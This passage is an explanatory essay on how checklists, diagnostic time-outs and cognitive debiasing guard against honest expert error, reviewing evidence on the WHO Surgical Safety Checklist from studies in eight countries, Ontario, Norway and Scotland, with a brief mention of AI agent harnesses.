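# Checklists, diagnostic time-outs and cognitive debiasing as protections against honest expert error, in medicine and in AI agents

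## What kind of expert failure can a procedure hope to catch?

Checklists, diagnostic time-outs and cognitive debiasing are procedures for protecting people from the mistakes of well-meaning experts. A checklist is a written list of things to do, confirm or consider. A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which a clinician reconsiders the working diagnosis, and cognitive debiasing is training or prompting meant to reduce systematic errors of judgement. Medicine borrowed the checklist from aviation and has since tried all three, with widely varying results. Developers now try similar procedures on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work towards a goal over many steps. An agent's scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and controls its steps, so it can impose a checklist or a pause.

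*What's the Trouble?* (Groopman, 2007) gives a clear example of honest expert error from a hospital near Halifax, Nova Scotia. A forest ranger in his early forties came to the emergency room with sharp chest pain. Pat Croskerry, the physician in charge that day, saw a trim, muscular man who had never smoked, had no family history of heart attack and was not sweating. His blood pressure, pulse and heart sounds were normal. Croskerry ordered an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray and blood tests for the enzymes that a damaged heart releases, which were also normal. He put the pain down to muscle strain from overexertion and told the ranger that his suspicion of a heart problem was "about zero". The next morning the ranger returned with a heart attack, which he survived.

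Croskerry had been neither lazy nor greedy. A colleague told him he would have ordered fewer tests than Croskerry did. The ranger had unstable angina, a surge of chest pain from diseased coronary arteries that can precede a heart attack. About half of such cases don't show up on an electrocardiogram, and the enzymes rise only after the heart muscle is damaged. Observation and a second enzyme test, or a stress test, might have revealed the problem. This was an honest error, meaning a wrong judgement or action by someone trying to do the task well rather than cheat. It was also a confident error, because Croskerry believed his judgement and stated it to the patient in the strongest terms.

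Much economic work on protecting clients from experts starts with the problem of cheating. Economists use the term credence goods for services whose quality the buyer cannot judge, often even afterwards, and medical advice is a standard example. A dishonest expert can exploit that ignorance by selling treatment the client does not need, and the natural remedy is to change prices or liability so that lying is no longer profitable. Even if that remedy worked perfectly, the ranger would still go home, because an expert who believes a wrong diagnosis reports it truthfully. A patient who cannot tell sound reassurance from mistaken reassurance has no reason to ask for a second opinion. Better incentives may lead doctors to make more effort, but a doctor who is sure of the answer sees no need for it.

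Schniter, Tracy and Zíka (2021), in *Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets*, point out that earlier experiments on credence goods let the expert identify the buyer's best option perfectly, so any bad advice had to be dishonest. They gave their experts a noisy signal instead, which made honest mistakes possible. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, describes a study in which David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu used more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases to compare how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia with how often they missed it. Skill, defined as diagnostic accuracy, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in missed cases. A policy aimed only at doctors' preferences would not address the variation due to skill.

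### Four sources of honest error

Honest errors have different causes, and a procedure that works against one kind can be useless against another. The usual starting point is the psychologist James Reason's classification, which sorts errors by what the person intended. In Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, slips and lapses are actions that do not go as planned. *What do family physicians consider an error?* summarizes Reason's slips as observable failures of attention and his lapses as internal failures of memory. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong.

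Reason then divides mistakes by what the person knew. Someone who makes a rule-based mistake thinks the problem is familiar and misapplies a good rule, applies a bad rule, or fails to apply a good one. His example is a family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses the meningitis. Knowledge-based mistakes happen in novel situations, where the person has no rule to apply. The two kinds can have the same result for the patient. A physician who adjusts an antibiotic for kidney disease but uses the wrong formula gives the wrong dose, and so does a junior doctor who makes no adjustment because he does not know that kidney disease requires one.

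An expert can err by forgetting a step, failing to communicate, reasoning badly from adequate knowledge, or lacking the necessary knowledge. Separating these four sources of error helps in choosing a protection.

A procedure can hope to catch forgotten steps, which Reason expects to be the most frequent single type of error because a step can be lost when a person forms the plan, holds it in memory, carries it out or reviews the work. Skill does not prevent these omissions, because practised routines run with little attention, which is what makes them fast. Reason calls absent-mindedness the penalty for being skilled. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. He certainly knew how tall the bus was, but he drove it under a low bridge, which sheared off the top deck and killed six people.

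Failures to communicate do not fit neatly into Reason's scheme, which describes the errors of one person at a time. Each member of a team may do their own part correctly while a fact that one of them knows never reaches the person who needs it. For example, if only the nurse has read about a patient's allergy, the surgeon will not learn of it by doing his own work more carefully.

Another of Groopman's cases shows faulty reasoning from adequate knowledge. Harrison Alter, an emergency physician in Arizona, had seen dozens of patients with viral pneumonia in three weeks when a woman in her sixties arrived breathing at almost twice the normal rate. Her X-ray was clear, her white-cell count was normal and her blood was slightly acidic. Alter decided that she had pneumonia at too early a stage to show. A few minutes later another doctor told him that she had aspirin poisoning, and Alter immediately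 knew this was right. His training had drilled the condition into him, and she was a textbook case. She had even mentioned taking "a few aspirin", which turned out to be several dozen. Alter had the knowledge he needed but had not used it. He had settled on an answer before considering or finding out enough, an error medical writers call premature closure.

Pausing does not help an expert who never had the relevant knowledge. A junior doctor who has never learned how kidney disease affects drug dosing needs to get that information from a colleague, a reference work or a checklist.

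*Analysis of Human Performance Deficiencies Associated With Surgical Adverse Events* (Suliburk, Buck and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence on how often each source contributes to harm. The study followed 5,365 operations at three hospitals over six months. Trainees and the senior surgeons involved classified the human failings behind each complication on a scheme modelled on Reason's, and a weekly conference then settled the classification. Of 188 adverse events, 106 involved human failings. The 192 failings identified included 38 classed as cognitive bias, 24 as communication, 7 as a deficit of knowledge, 3 as memory lapses and only one as "optimizing or personal gain".

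Surgeons who classify their own cases in front of colleagues have little reason to admit to greed or ignorance, so the figures of one and seven may be too low. Checklists already in use may partly explain why there were only three memory lapses. The four sources cover only 72 of the 192 failings. Most of the others were failures to recognise a problem, lapses of attention, or technical errors in the operation itself, and a checklist cannot improve a surgeon's manual control. But in 13 of the 37 technical errors, the investigators judged that a cognitive error had come first. They traced one to a telephone call that distracted the surgeon in the operating room.

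Reasoning failures matter more in diagnosis. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, examined 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of them fatal. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 percent and organisational problems, such as poor teamwork or inefficient processes, to 65 percent, so the two often overlapped. Premature closure was the most common single cause and inadequate knowledge was uncommon, although researchers still dispute whether bias or missing knowledge is the main cause of misdiagnosis. Reviewers who know how a case ended can easily see bias in reasoning that would have looked sensible at the time. Croskerry's reasoning, for example, would have been right about most fit men in their forties with chest pain, because most of them do not have heart disease.

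### What each protection targets

The checklist began as a remedy for forgotten steps. On 30 October 1935 the prototype of a four-engined bomber, the Boeing Model 299, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, rose to about 300 feet, stalled and crashed. The pilot, Major Ployer Hill, was an experienced test pilot but had never flown this aircraft. He and Boeing's own test pilot, who was aboard to advise, died of their injuries. The official findings, in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), attributed the crash to a locked elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, repeat the usual account, in which the pilot forgot to release the lock. The investigating board was less sure, and allowed that the crew might have released the lock only partway or that the mechanism might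 have failed, though it had no evidence of an earlier malfunction.

Whatever the exact cause of the crash, the Army Air Corps concluded that its crews should not rely on memory alone. *The Checklist* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) reports that its personnel wrote checklists for takeoff, flight, before landing and after landing. A British squadron commander had written something close to a modern checklist in 1918, but the crash made checklists standard practice.

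Pilots use such lists in two ways. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, watched 42 airline crews at work and interviewed pilots from seven carriers. With a "do-list", one pilot reads each item aloud and the other carries it out. In the "challenge-response" method, the crew sets up the aircraft from memory and then uses the list to confirm that the critical items are in place. The crew therefore has two chances to complete a critical step, where a do-list gives them only one. If an interruption breaks the sequence of a do-list, an omitted item can easily go unnoticed. Both methods also let the pilots watch each other.

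Adding items to a checklist does not always make it safer. Degani and Wiener describe an airline whose checklist for one short-haul jet had 81 items from engine start to takeoff. The jet might make many flights in a day, and the airline's pilots worried that crews were not following the list properly. A crew that skips most of a long list may fail to confirm the few items that could kill them if missed.

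Surgical checklists apply the same idea to operations. They target forgotten steps and failures to communicate, the second by having the team talk to one another before the first incision. This pause is called the surgical time-out, and it is different from the diagnostic time-out. An early international project reported that surgical deaths fell by about half.

Diagnosis poses a harder problem, because the thing to confirm is a judgement. Ely and colleagues proposed two kinds of checklist. A process checklist lists general reasoning steps without naming specific answers. With theirs, the doctor takes a complete history in person, examines the patient with a purpose, and pauses to ask whether bias has affected the judgement and what the worst case would be. A content checklist lists specific items to check or consider. Theirs cover the differential diagnosis, the set of conditions that could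 explain the patient's symptoms. The one for a fast heartbeat runs from anxiety and pain to heart attack and a clot in the lung, and marks the diagnoses that doctors must not miss and those they commonly do miss.

A process checklist can help only a doctor who already has the right answer somewhere in memory, so it can address only faulty reasoning. A content checklist can also list a disease that the doctor never learned to connect with the symptom, but it does not teach him to recognise that disease, and it cannot help with anything missing from the list. Ely and colleagues give an example from one author's clinic. A 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease was still short of breath after treatment, and a review of the breathlessness list prompted a blood test and then a scan, which showed clots in her lungs. They add that many other reviews had changed nothing, and many had led to tests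 that came back negative.

They also doubt how far the aviation analogy applies. Nobody can see whether a doctor has "considered" a diagnosis the way they can see whether a switch is on. Pilots and surgical teams read their lists aloud to each other, but diagnosis is mostly silent work by one person. It may also take days, with no natural point to stop and check as there is before takeoff.

The diagnostic time-out creates such a moment by prompting the doctor to ask why this could not be something else, or to imagine that the diagnosis has proved wrong and work out what they missed. Both the time-out and cognitive debiasing are based on the two-process account of thinking. Type 1 processes are fast, intuitive and largely unconscious, and experienced clinicians use them to recognise most common conditions. Type 2 processes are slow, deliberate and effortful. On this account, an expert goes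 wrong when a case looks enough like a familiar pattern to trigger the Type 1 answer and nothing prompts Type 2 reasoning to check it. A time-out forces that check, while debiasing tries to teach the expert to notice when one is needed, by explaining errors such as anchoring (sticking to an early impression after contrary evidence arrives) and availability (overrating whatever comes to mind easily, as Alter did with pneumonia).

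Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. UCSF's *Primer 3* (2025) notes that overconfidence in a wrong diagnosis may keep Type 2 reasoning, the slow kind, from starting at all. Because the experts who most need to pause feel the least need to, there is reason to have a rule or another person impose the pause. The primer also points out that Type 2 reasoning is itself prone to error and can overload working memory. A pause can correct a diagnosis only if the first answer came from a faulty intuition and the doctor has the knowledge to replace it. Without that knowledge, neither a time-out nor debiasing can help.

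### When a check does more good than harm

A check can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of cases that an expert gets right before any check. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong answers that the check turns into right ones, and the spoil rate, *s*, is the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones. Afterwards the expert still has the right answers that survived, a(1 − s), and gains the wrong answers that the check corrected, (1 − a)c:

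accuracy after the check = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting *a* leaves a net change of (1 − a)c − a·s, so the check helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than a·s. The table applies this to a check with a catch rate of 0.30, which corrects three in ten wrong answers.

| Accuracy before | Spoil rate | Wrong answers caught, per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled, per 1,000 cases | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
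| 0.90 | 0.02 | 30 | 18 | 0.912 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 30 | 45 | 0.885 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 150 | 25 | 0.625 |

With a spoil rate of 0.05, the same check makes a poor expert much better but a good one worse, because the good expert has few errors to catch and many right answers to spoil. For a check to improve accuracy, the catch rate divided by the spoil rate must exceed a/(1 − a), the odds that the first answer was right. Ely and colleagues put diagnostic error at roughly 10 to 15 percent, which makes those odds between about six to one and nine to one. A check on every diagnosis would therefore have to be more than about six to nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

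Checklists suit forgotten steps well partly because checking a step rarely undoes it. A pilot who confirms that the controls are unlocked will almost never lock them in the process, so the check is worthwhile even for a crew that almost never forgets. Reopening a diagnosis is riskier, because a doctor can abandon a correct answer after further thought or a false-positive test.

A study that reports only accuracy before and after a check doesn't show how many wrong answers the check corrected or how many right answers it spoiled. Accuracy would rise from 0.90 to 0.912 if the check corrected 30% of wrong answers and spoiled 2% of right ones, or if it corrected 12% of wrong answers and spoiled none. The first check could be improved by protecting right answers, while the second could be improved only by catching more errors.

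One way to improve the balance is to check only the cases where the first answer is more likely to be wrong. Ely and colleagues warn that confidence predicts diagnostic accuracy poorly, and a check that ran only when the expert had doubts would have missed the ranger's case. They suggest using outward signs as triggers instead, such as a patient who does not respond to the first treatment or who comes back to the emergency room with the same complaint.

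The formula also treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, but some harm patients much more than others. If each error caught prevents a harm H and each right answer spoiled causes a harm h, the condition becomes (1 − a)c·H > a·s·h. Keeping a ranger with a strained muscle overnight for a second enzyme test takes one night of his time, but a ranger sent home with unstable angina may die. A check on chest pain can therefore be worth having even if it lowers the share of correct diagnoses, provided that the burden it places on every patient it delays stays small.

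## Does the surgical safety checklist reduce deaths and complications?

Medicine has tested checklists on the largest scale in surgery, and most of the tests concern the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. The operating team goes through its 19 items at three pauses. At the "sign-in", before anaesthesia, the team confirms the patient's identity and the planned procedure and checks that the surgical site is marked. It also checks that the pulse oximeter, which tracks oxygen in the blood, is working, and asks whether the patient has a difficult airway or may lose a lot of blood.

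At the "time-out", just before the incision, team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient, site and procedure once more, and check that the patient has had antibiotics if the operation calls for them. At the "sign-out", before the patient leaves the operating room, they confirm the counts of instruments, sponges and needles and the labels on any specimens. WHO meant hospitals to adapt the list (Merseburger, 2026, *World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*), and many have.

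The checklist has no item for reconsidering a diagnosis. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways in which the checklist might help. An item can prevent a specific harm, as when a reminder about antibiotics prevents an infection. The pauses may also improve teamwork, which could reduce harms that no item mentions. The main studies measured deaths and complications, not how many errors teams caught by using the checklist.

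### The eight-hospital study

The checklist became famous through a 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues of eight hospitals in eight countries. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients having non-cardiac surgery before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024) report in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* that complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

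De Jager and colleagues' breakdown by country shows that the improvement was uneven. The hospitals in Jordan and the Philippines had significant falls in both deaths and complications, and the one in England had a significant fall in complications only. The hospitals in India, the United States, Tanzania, Canada and New Zealand had no significant changes. The largest change was in the Philippines, where complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Better use of antibiotics could plausibly explain the fall in wound infections there, from 20.5% to 3.6%. Deaths there fell from 1.4% to none, but 1.4% is only six or seven people in a hospital of average size for the study.

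Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, who later studied the checklist in Ontario, doubted that it could halve deaths. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), they point out that, on earlier estimates, even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Halving them would also exceed the combined effect of the items on the list. North American hospitals had already required several of those items, including marking the site and verifying the patient's identity, for years.

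In a before-and-after comparison like the 2009 one, the effects of other changes can be mistaken for effects of the checklist, and surgery has often been getting safer anyway. Qaiser and colleagues describe a study of Auckland City Hospital, which introduced the checklist in November 2007. The researchers compared 9,475 patients from the 18 months before with 10,589 afterwards. On average, the later patients spent one more day alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after surgery. But results at the hospital improved throughout 2004 to 2013, so the extra day may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

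Regression to the mean can produce a false improvement even where there is no trend. Suppose a hospital operates on 500 patients a quarter and an average of 1% of them, or five, die. By chance alone, nine or more patients will die in about one quarter in fifteen. If managers introduce a checklist after a quarter with nine deaths, and the next quarter has the usual five, the checklist will seem to have cut deaths by 44%.

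Short follow-up adds to the uncertainty. The 2009 study compared three months before the checklist was introduced with three months after. De Jager and colleagues note that this could overstate or understate the checklist's effect. Staff may use a new checklist more carefully than they will a year later, or a change in how teams work may take longer than three months to show. Staff may also take more care in all their work when they know researchers are watching.

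Counting only the operations in which staff completed the checklist can also exaggerate its benefit. At one Dutch hospital, staff completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports that, compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death there were 0.23 times as high where staff completed it, 1.16 times where they completed part of it, and 1.57 times where they did not use it. The checklist is unlikely to explain all of this difference, because staff were more likely to skip it in emergencies, when patients were already at greater risk. Across all patients, the death rate fell from 3.13% to 2.85%, a much smaller change than among patients whose checklists were completed.

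### Ontario

A study in Ontario repeated the 2009 comparison on a far larger scale. From July 2010 the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues asked every surgical hospital when it had started using one. They compared a three-month period before that date with a three-month period after it, excluding the three months immediately before and after adoption. The 101 hospitals they could analyse performed 109,341 procedures in the first period and 106,370 in the second. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

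No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five such changes among 101 hospitals. Unplanned returns to the operating room fell slightly, from 1.94% to 1.78%, while blood clots in the deep veins rose from 0.03% to 0.07%. When researchers test this many outcomes, a few will differ by chance, and it is hard to see how a checklist would cause clots.

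Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths among patients under 18, who had about 7,700 procedures in each period, or in any other age group. O'Leary and colleagues later studied children's surgery in the province separately and also found no improvement.

The usual weaknesses of a before-and-after study do not easily explain this result. Hospitals adopted the checklist around a provincial deadline, 37 of them in April 2010 alone, so few can have adopted it in response to poor recent results. Surgical results tend to improve over time, which would have made the checklist look better than it was. The data on complications were weaker because they came from administrative records. About 61% of the procedures were day cases, in which patients rarely die, but deaths did not fall significantly among inpatients (1.71% to 1.58%) or emergency patients (4.51% to 4.12%) either. Critics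 mostly blamed poor use of the checklist, although hospitals reported using it in at least 92% of operations.

The checklist may have reduced deaths in Ontario even though the result was not statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. For an outcome as rare as death, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks with and without the checklist, so the interval rules out a halving of deaths but allows a reduction of up to a fifth. If the observed difference of 0.06 percentage points were real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths in every 100,000 operations, which would justify the short time the checklist takes.

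Detecting a difference that small takes an enormous study. Suppose the death rate is *p*₁ without the checklist and *p*₂ with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about *n* patients:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the difference is squared in the denominator. The table shows the formula's results for the falls in deaths observed in the 2009 study, in Ontario and in a randomised trial in Norway.

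| Study | Observed fall in deaths | Patients needed in each group | Size of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 1.5% to 0.8% | about 3,600 | 3,733 and 3,955 |
| Norway | 1.6% to 1.0% | about 5,600 | 1,778 and 2,033 |
| Ontario | 0.71% to 0.65% | about 295,000 | 109,341 and 106,370 |

These numbers apply only if each patient's result is independent of the others. Patients in the same hospital share surgeons, wards and infections, so a real study needs more patients. Even the Ontario study, with more than 200,000 procedures, was too small to confirm a reduction of the size it observed.

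### The Norwegian randomised trial

A randomised trial can deal with background trends more directly. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals in 2009 and 2010. All five surgical specialties began without the checklist. After a three-month baseline, they adopted it one at a time, three to four weeks apart, in random order. The researchers could therefore compare specialties that were using the checklist with those that had not yet started, over the same weeks, and allow for anything that affected them all.

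The design suits the checklist because a surgical team can hardly use it for one patient and forget it for the next. Hospitals also don't have to withdraw something they believe protects patients. But operations with the checklist mostly happen later than those without it, so the analysis has to adjust for time. Norway had only three or four months, out of ten, when some specialties used the checklist and others did not. The remaining months add little more than a before-and-after comparison.

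Complications fell from 19.9% of 2,212 procedures before the rollout to 12.4% of 3,083 procedures after it. In the 2,263 procedures where the team used all three parts of the checklist, the rate was 11.5%. The 12.4% figure is better for judging the policy because it includes the patients whose teams skipped the list, which avoids the selection problem in the Dutch data. Later papers sometimes mix the two analyses. Storesund, Haugen and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System ...*, describe the fall from 19.9% to 12.4% as a 42% reduction, but it is a 38% reduction. The 42% figure is correct for the fall to 11.5%.

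Together, the two figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 procedures where the team used only part of the checklist or none of it, which is also well below 19.9%. Either the rollout improved care even where teams didn't complete the checklist, or something else was reducing complications as well.

One possible explanation is the mix of operations. Orthopaedic surgery has far fewer complications than heart and chest surgery, and it made up 33% of procedures in the control group but 55% of those with the full checklist. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, existing illness, urgency and type of anaesthesia, and the odds of a complication were still 1.95 times as high without the checklist. This estimate compares the controls only with procedures that used the full checklist. The analysis also treated procedures as independent, although a new surgeon or an outbreak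 of infection can affect hundreds of patients in one specialty. Because the trial included only five specialties, the uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval of 1.59 to 2.40.

Different complications fell in different studies, which is also puzzling. In Norway, respiratory complications halved, from 6.4% to 3.2%, and cardiac complications fell from 6.4% to 4.3%, but the fall in surgical-site infections was not significant. In the 2009 study, surgical-site infections fell by almost half and pneumonia did not change. If the checklist worked mainly through particular items, such as the one on antibiotics, the same complications should fall each time. Better teamwork might reduce different complications in different hospitals, but so might changes unrelated to the checklist.

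The trial did not settle whether the checklist reduces deaths. The overall death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a fall from 8% to 6%, but deaths turned out to be much rarer. The death rate did fall significantly in the smaller hospital, from 1.9% to 0.2%, but that was roughly a dozen deaths before the checklist and one after. In the larger hospital, it went from 1.4% to 1.3%.

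de Jager and colleagues found one other randomised trial, by Chaudhary and colleagues in India, with 700 patients having gastrointestinal surgery. Deaths were 10% without the checklist and 5.7% with it. The share of patients with any complication did not differ significantly, at 52% and 46%, but serious complications were less frequent with the checklist. This is some of the best evidence that the checklist can save lives, though it comes from one small trial of patients at very high risk.

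### National and international data

Scotland's results look much better than Ontario's. A study by Ramsay and colleagues, which Qaiser and colleagues include, followed admissions to Scottish hospitals from 2000 to 2014 and found a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery with the introduction of the checklist. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the rollout, 0.069 while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and 0.019 afterwards. Patients who had no surgery did not show the same improvement.

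The many years of data show that the fall did not simply continue an earlier trend, and the comparison with patients who did not have surgery makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation. The study cannot separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes to surgery in the same years. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider national patient safety programme, so the 36.6% may partly reflect the rest of that programme.

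Another approach is to compare patients treated with and without the checklist over the same period. *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues, 2017) did this with data from the International Surgical Outcomes Study (ISOS). In each country, hospitals recorded adults having planned inpatient surgery during one week in 2014. The analysis covered 44,814 patients in 497 hospitals and 27 countries, and about 90% had the checklist. Of the patients with the checklist, 163 (0.4%) died in hospital, compared with 44 (1.0%) of those without it. After adjustment for the patients' health and type of surgery, the odds ratio for death was 0.49, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.77. Complications were about equally common in both groups, at 16.7% and 16.9%.

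It is hard to see how the checklist could halve deaths without preventing complications. It would have to make teams better at saving patients after complications, and that work usually happens on the ward, after the checklist is finished. More likely, hospitals that use the checklist routinely also care better for very sick patients, and Abbott and colleagues say their result could reflect this. Part of the apparent benefit could also come from safer health systems using the checklist more often, because the model of deaths allowed only for differences between hospitals. The model of complications also allowed for differences between countries, but the model of deaths would not converge when countries were included.

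### Checklists before and after the operation

Many surgical complications begin outside the operating room, where the WHO list does not apply. The Surgical Patient Safety System (SURPASS), developed in the Netherlands, adds checklists for the doctors and nurses who look after the patient from admission to discharge. Each completes a list before the patient moves on to the next stage. The original Dutch before-and-after study reported fewer complications and deaths.

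Storesund and colleagues added the preoperative and postoperative SURPASS lists in three departments of a Norwegian hospital that already used the WHO checklist. They added the lists one department at a time, in an order that was not randomised. Over 29 months, they compared 3,892 procedures before the lists were introduced with 5,117 afterwards. When they counted every procedure, whether or not staff completed the lists, the odds ratio for complications was 0.73 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.98). Deaths and length of stay did not change.

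Complications rose slightly in three comparison units that had only the WHO checklist, so a general improvement in surgery is unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers had invited departments with committed managers and a good record of using the WHO checklist, and less willing departments might gain less. Benefits were larger where staff completed the lists. Completing the preoperative lists was associated with 0.42 times the odds of an emergency reoperation, and completing the postoperative lists with 0.32 times the odds of an unplanned readmission. These figures need the same caution as the Dutch ones, since staff may find it easier to complete every list for patients who are doing well.

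The same Norwegian research group has since given patients their own checklist, the Patient Safety Checklist (PASC), with 26 items for before surgery and 22 for after. One item covers whether the patient takes blood-thinning medication, with instructions on how to manage it and when to call the ward. Patients may know about a drug or symptom that nobody on the surgical team has asked about, so a patient checklist addresses a communication failure that a staff checklist could miss.

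The group tested PASC in a stepped-wedge randomised trial with 8,559 participants, according to the registry entry in Veeva's *Development and implementation of patient safety checklists before during and after*. The trial's main results on complications do not appear to have been published yet. In a smaller study within the trial, *Effect of a patient-driven perioperative intervention on health literacy*, Austarheim, Harris and colleagues (2026) sent 700 patients a questionnaire about how well they could find, understand and use health information. The 345 who replied scored about the same with and without PASC in all nine areas, though many gave the highest possible answers, which left little room for improvement. In *Surgical patients' experiences with the Patients' Safety Checklist (PASC)*, Harris, Wæhle and colleagues (2025) interviewed patients, who described the list as useful and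 said it had led them to act on safety matters. Neither study can show whether PASC prevents complications.

### Why the reviews disagree

Pooled estimates of the WHO checklist's benefit have shrunk as larger studies have appeared. In an early meta-analysis of three before-and-after studies, which Urbach and colleagues cite, the relative risk was 0.57 for death and 0.63 for complications. Abbott and colleagues pooled 11 studies with 453,292 patients, including ISOS and Ontario, and found statistically significant odds ratios of 0.75 for death and 0.73 for complications. However, most of the studies were observational, and pooling cannot remove a bias they share.

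The results of the studies in that meta-analysis also varied widely. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies goes beyond what chance would produce, was 87% for deaths and 89% for complications. An average of such different results is a poor guide to what any particular hospital should expect. Adding up the patients from all the studies would be worse, because it would make the checklist look harmful. Complications occurred in 7.4% of patients with the checklist and 4.9% of those without it. ISOS skews these totals because it recorded complications in about 17% of its patients and contributed nearly nine times as many patients with the checklist as without. A proper meta-analysis avoids this distortion by comparing patients within each study before combining the results.

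Other reviewers have counted studies instead of pooling them, and their results depend on what they counted. Qaiser and colleagues report that deaths decreased in 12 of 13 studies and complications in 9 of 10, and conclude that the checklist improves outcomes. Their count includes decreases that were not statistically significant, such as the one in deaths in Ontario. De Jager and colleagues counted only significant changes, and found that deaths fell in 4 of 18 studies and complications in 10 of 20, while each rose in one. They concluded that the effects were inconsistent and that background trends, confounding and selective publication might explain many of the improvements. Neither method is a good substitute for estimating the effect, because the first gives a tiny decrease the same weight as a large one and the second treats a study that was too small to detect a benefit as if it had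 found none.

In the second review, none of the studies in developed nations showed a significant fall in deaths, while 75% of those in developing nations did. A larger benefit in poorer countries is plausible, because a checklist can catch more errors where hospitals often give antibiotics late or have no routine for counting sponges, and can prevent more deaths where one patient in ten dies. But the whole review found only four significant falls, so the 75% probably means three studies out of four. Of the four poorer countries in the 2009 study, Jordan and the Philippines had significant falls, but India and Tanzania did not. When Abbott and colleagues split the ISOS hospitals by national income, the results were similar in both groups.

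For a well-equipped hospital that already performs most of the checklist's steps, the Ontario results probably give the most realistic range for the effect on deaths, from a reduction of about a fifth to no benefit. The evidence on complications is harder to reconcile, because they fell sharply in Norway but not in Ontario, and both places have wealthy public health systems.

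## Why does the same checklist help in some hospitals and not in others?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap between results like Norway's and Ontario's, and more than one may be true. Ontario's teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The checklist may work by improving teamwork, which a form cannot do alone. It may instead work by making particular steps more reliable, which helps only where teams used to miss them. Hospitals that already performed well may have had little room to improve. Weak study designs may also have exaggerated the early benefits, which would leave less of a difference to explain.

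### Ticking without checking

Lucian Leape, a former surgeon who studied patient safety at Harvard, wrote the editorial that accompanied the Ontario study. The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* quotes his view that the checklist probably failed there because "it was not actually used". The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* reports his argument that when a hospital requires a checklist, the person responsible for the form will make sure every box is ticked, whether or not the team did the checks. Unless someone watches, nobody knows how often teams do them.

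After the first three months of public reporting, Ontario's hospitals said they used the checklist in at least 98% of operations. Leape thought the true figure was much lower. Observers in Britain had found 55% compliance with the checks before surgery and 9% with those after it. Atul Gawande, who led the development of the WHO checklist, objected similarly in The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don't*, comparing the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug.

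Urbach and colleagues had already conceded that poor adherence might explain their result. In their reply to the critics, they objected that almost everyone blamed Ontario's hospitals and few considered that the checklist itself might not work. They had used the same methods as the studies that found large benefits. The province did not require team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals had run some kind of special programme to introduce the checklist. The researchers had also compared early adopters with late ones, assuming that keener hospitals would adopt the checklist sooner. Early adopters did no better, although adoption dates are weak evidence of what teams do in the operating room.

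Leape was probably right that the records overstated use. Urbach himself co-wrote *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014) with Gagliardi, Straus and other colleagues. It drew on interviews with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, and found that teams reviewed the list inconsistently and that staff often recorded it as complete when it was not.

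A rough calculation shows how poor the use would have to be to explain Ontario's result. Suppose that a checklist performed properly reduces a harm by a fraction *r*, that a form ticked without checking does nothing, and that teams perform the checklist properly in a fraction *f* of operations. Then:

overall reduction = f × r

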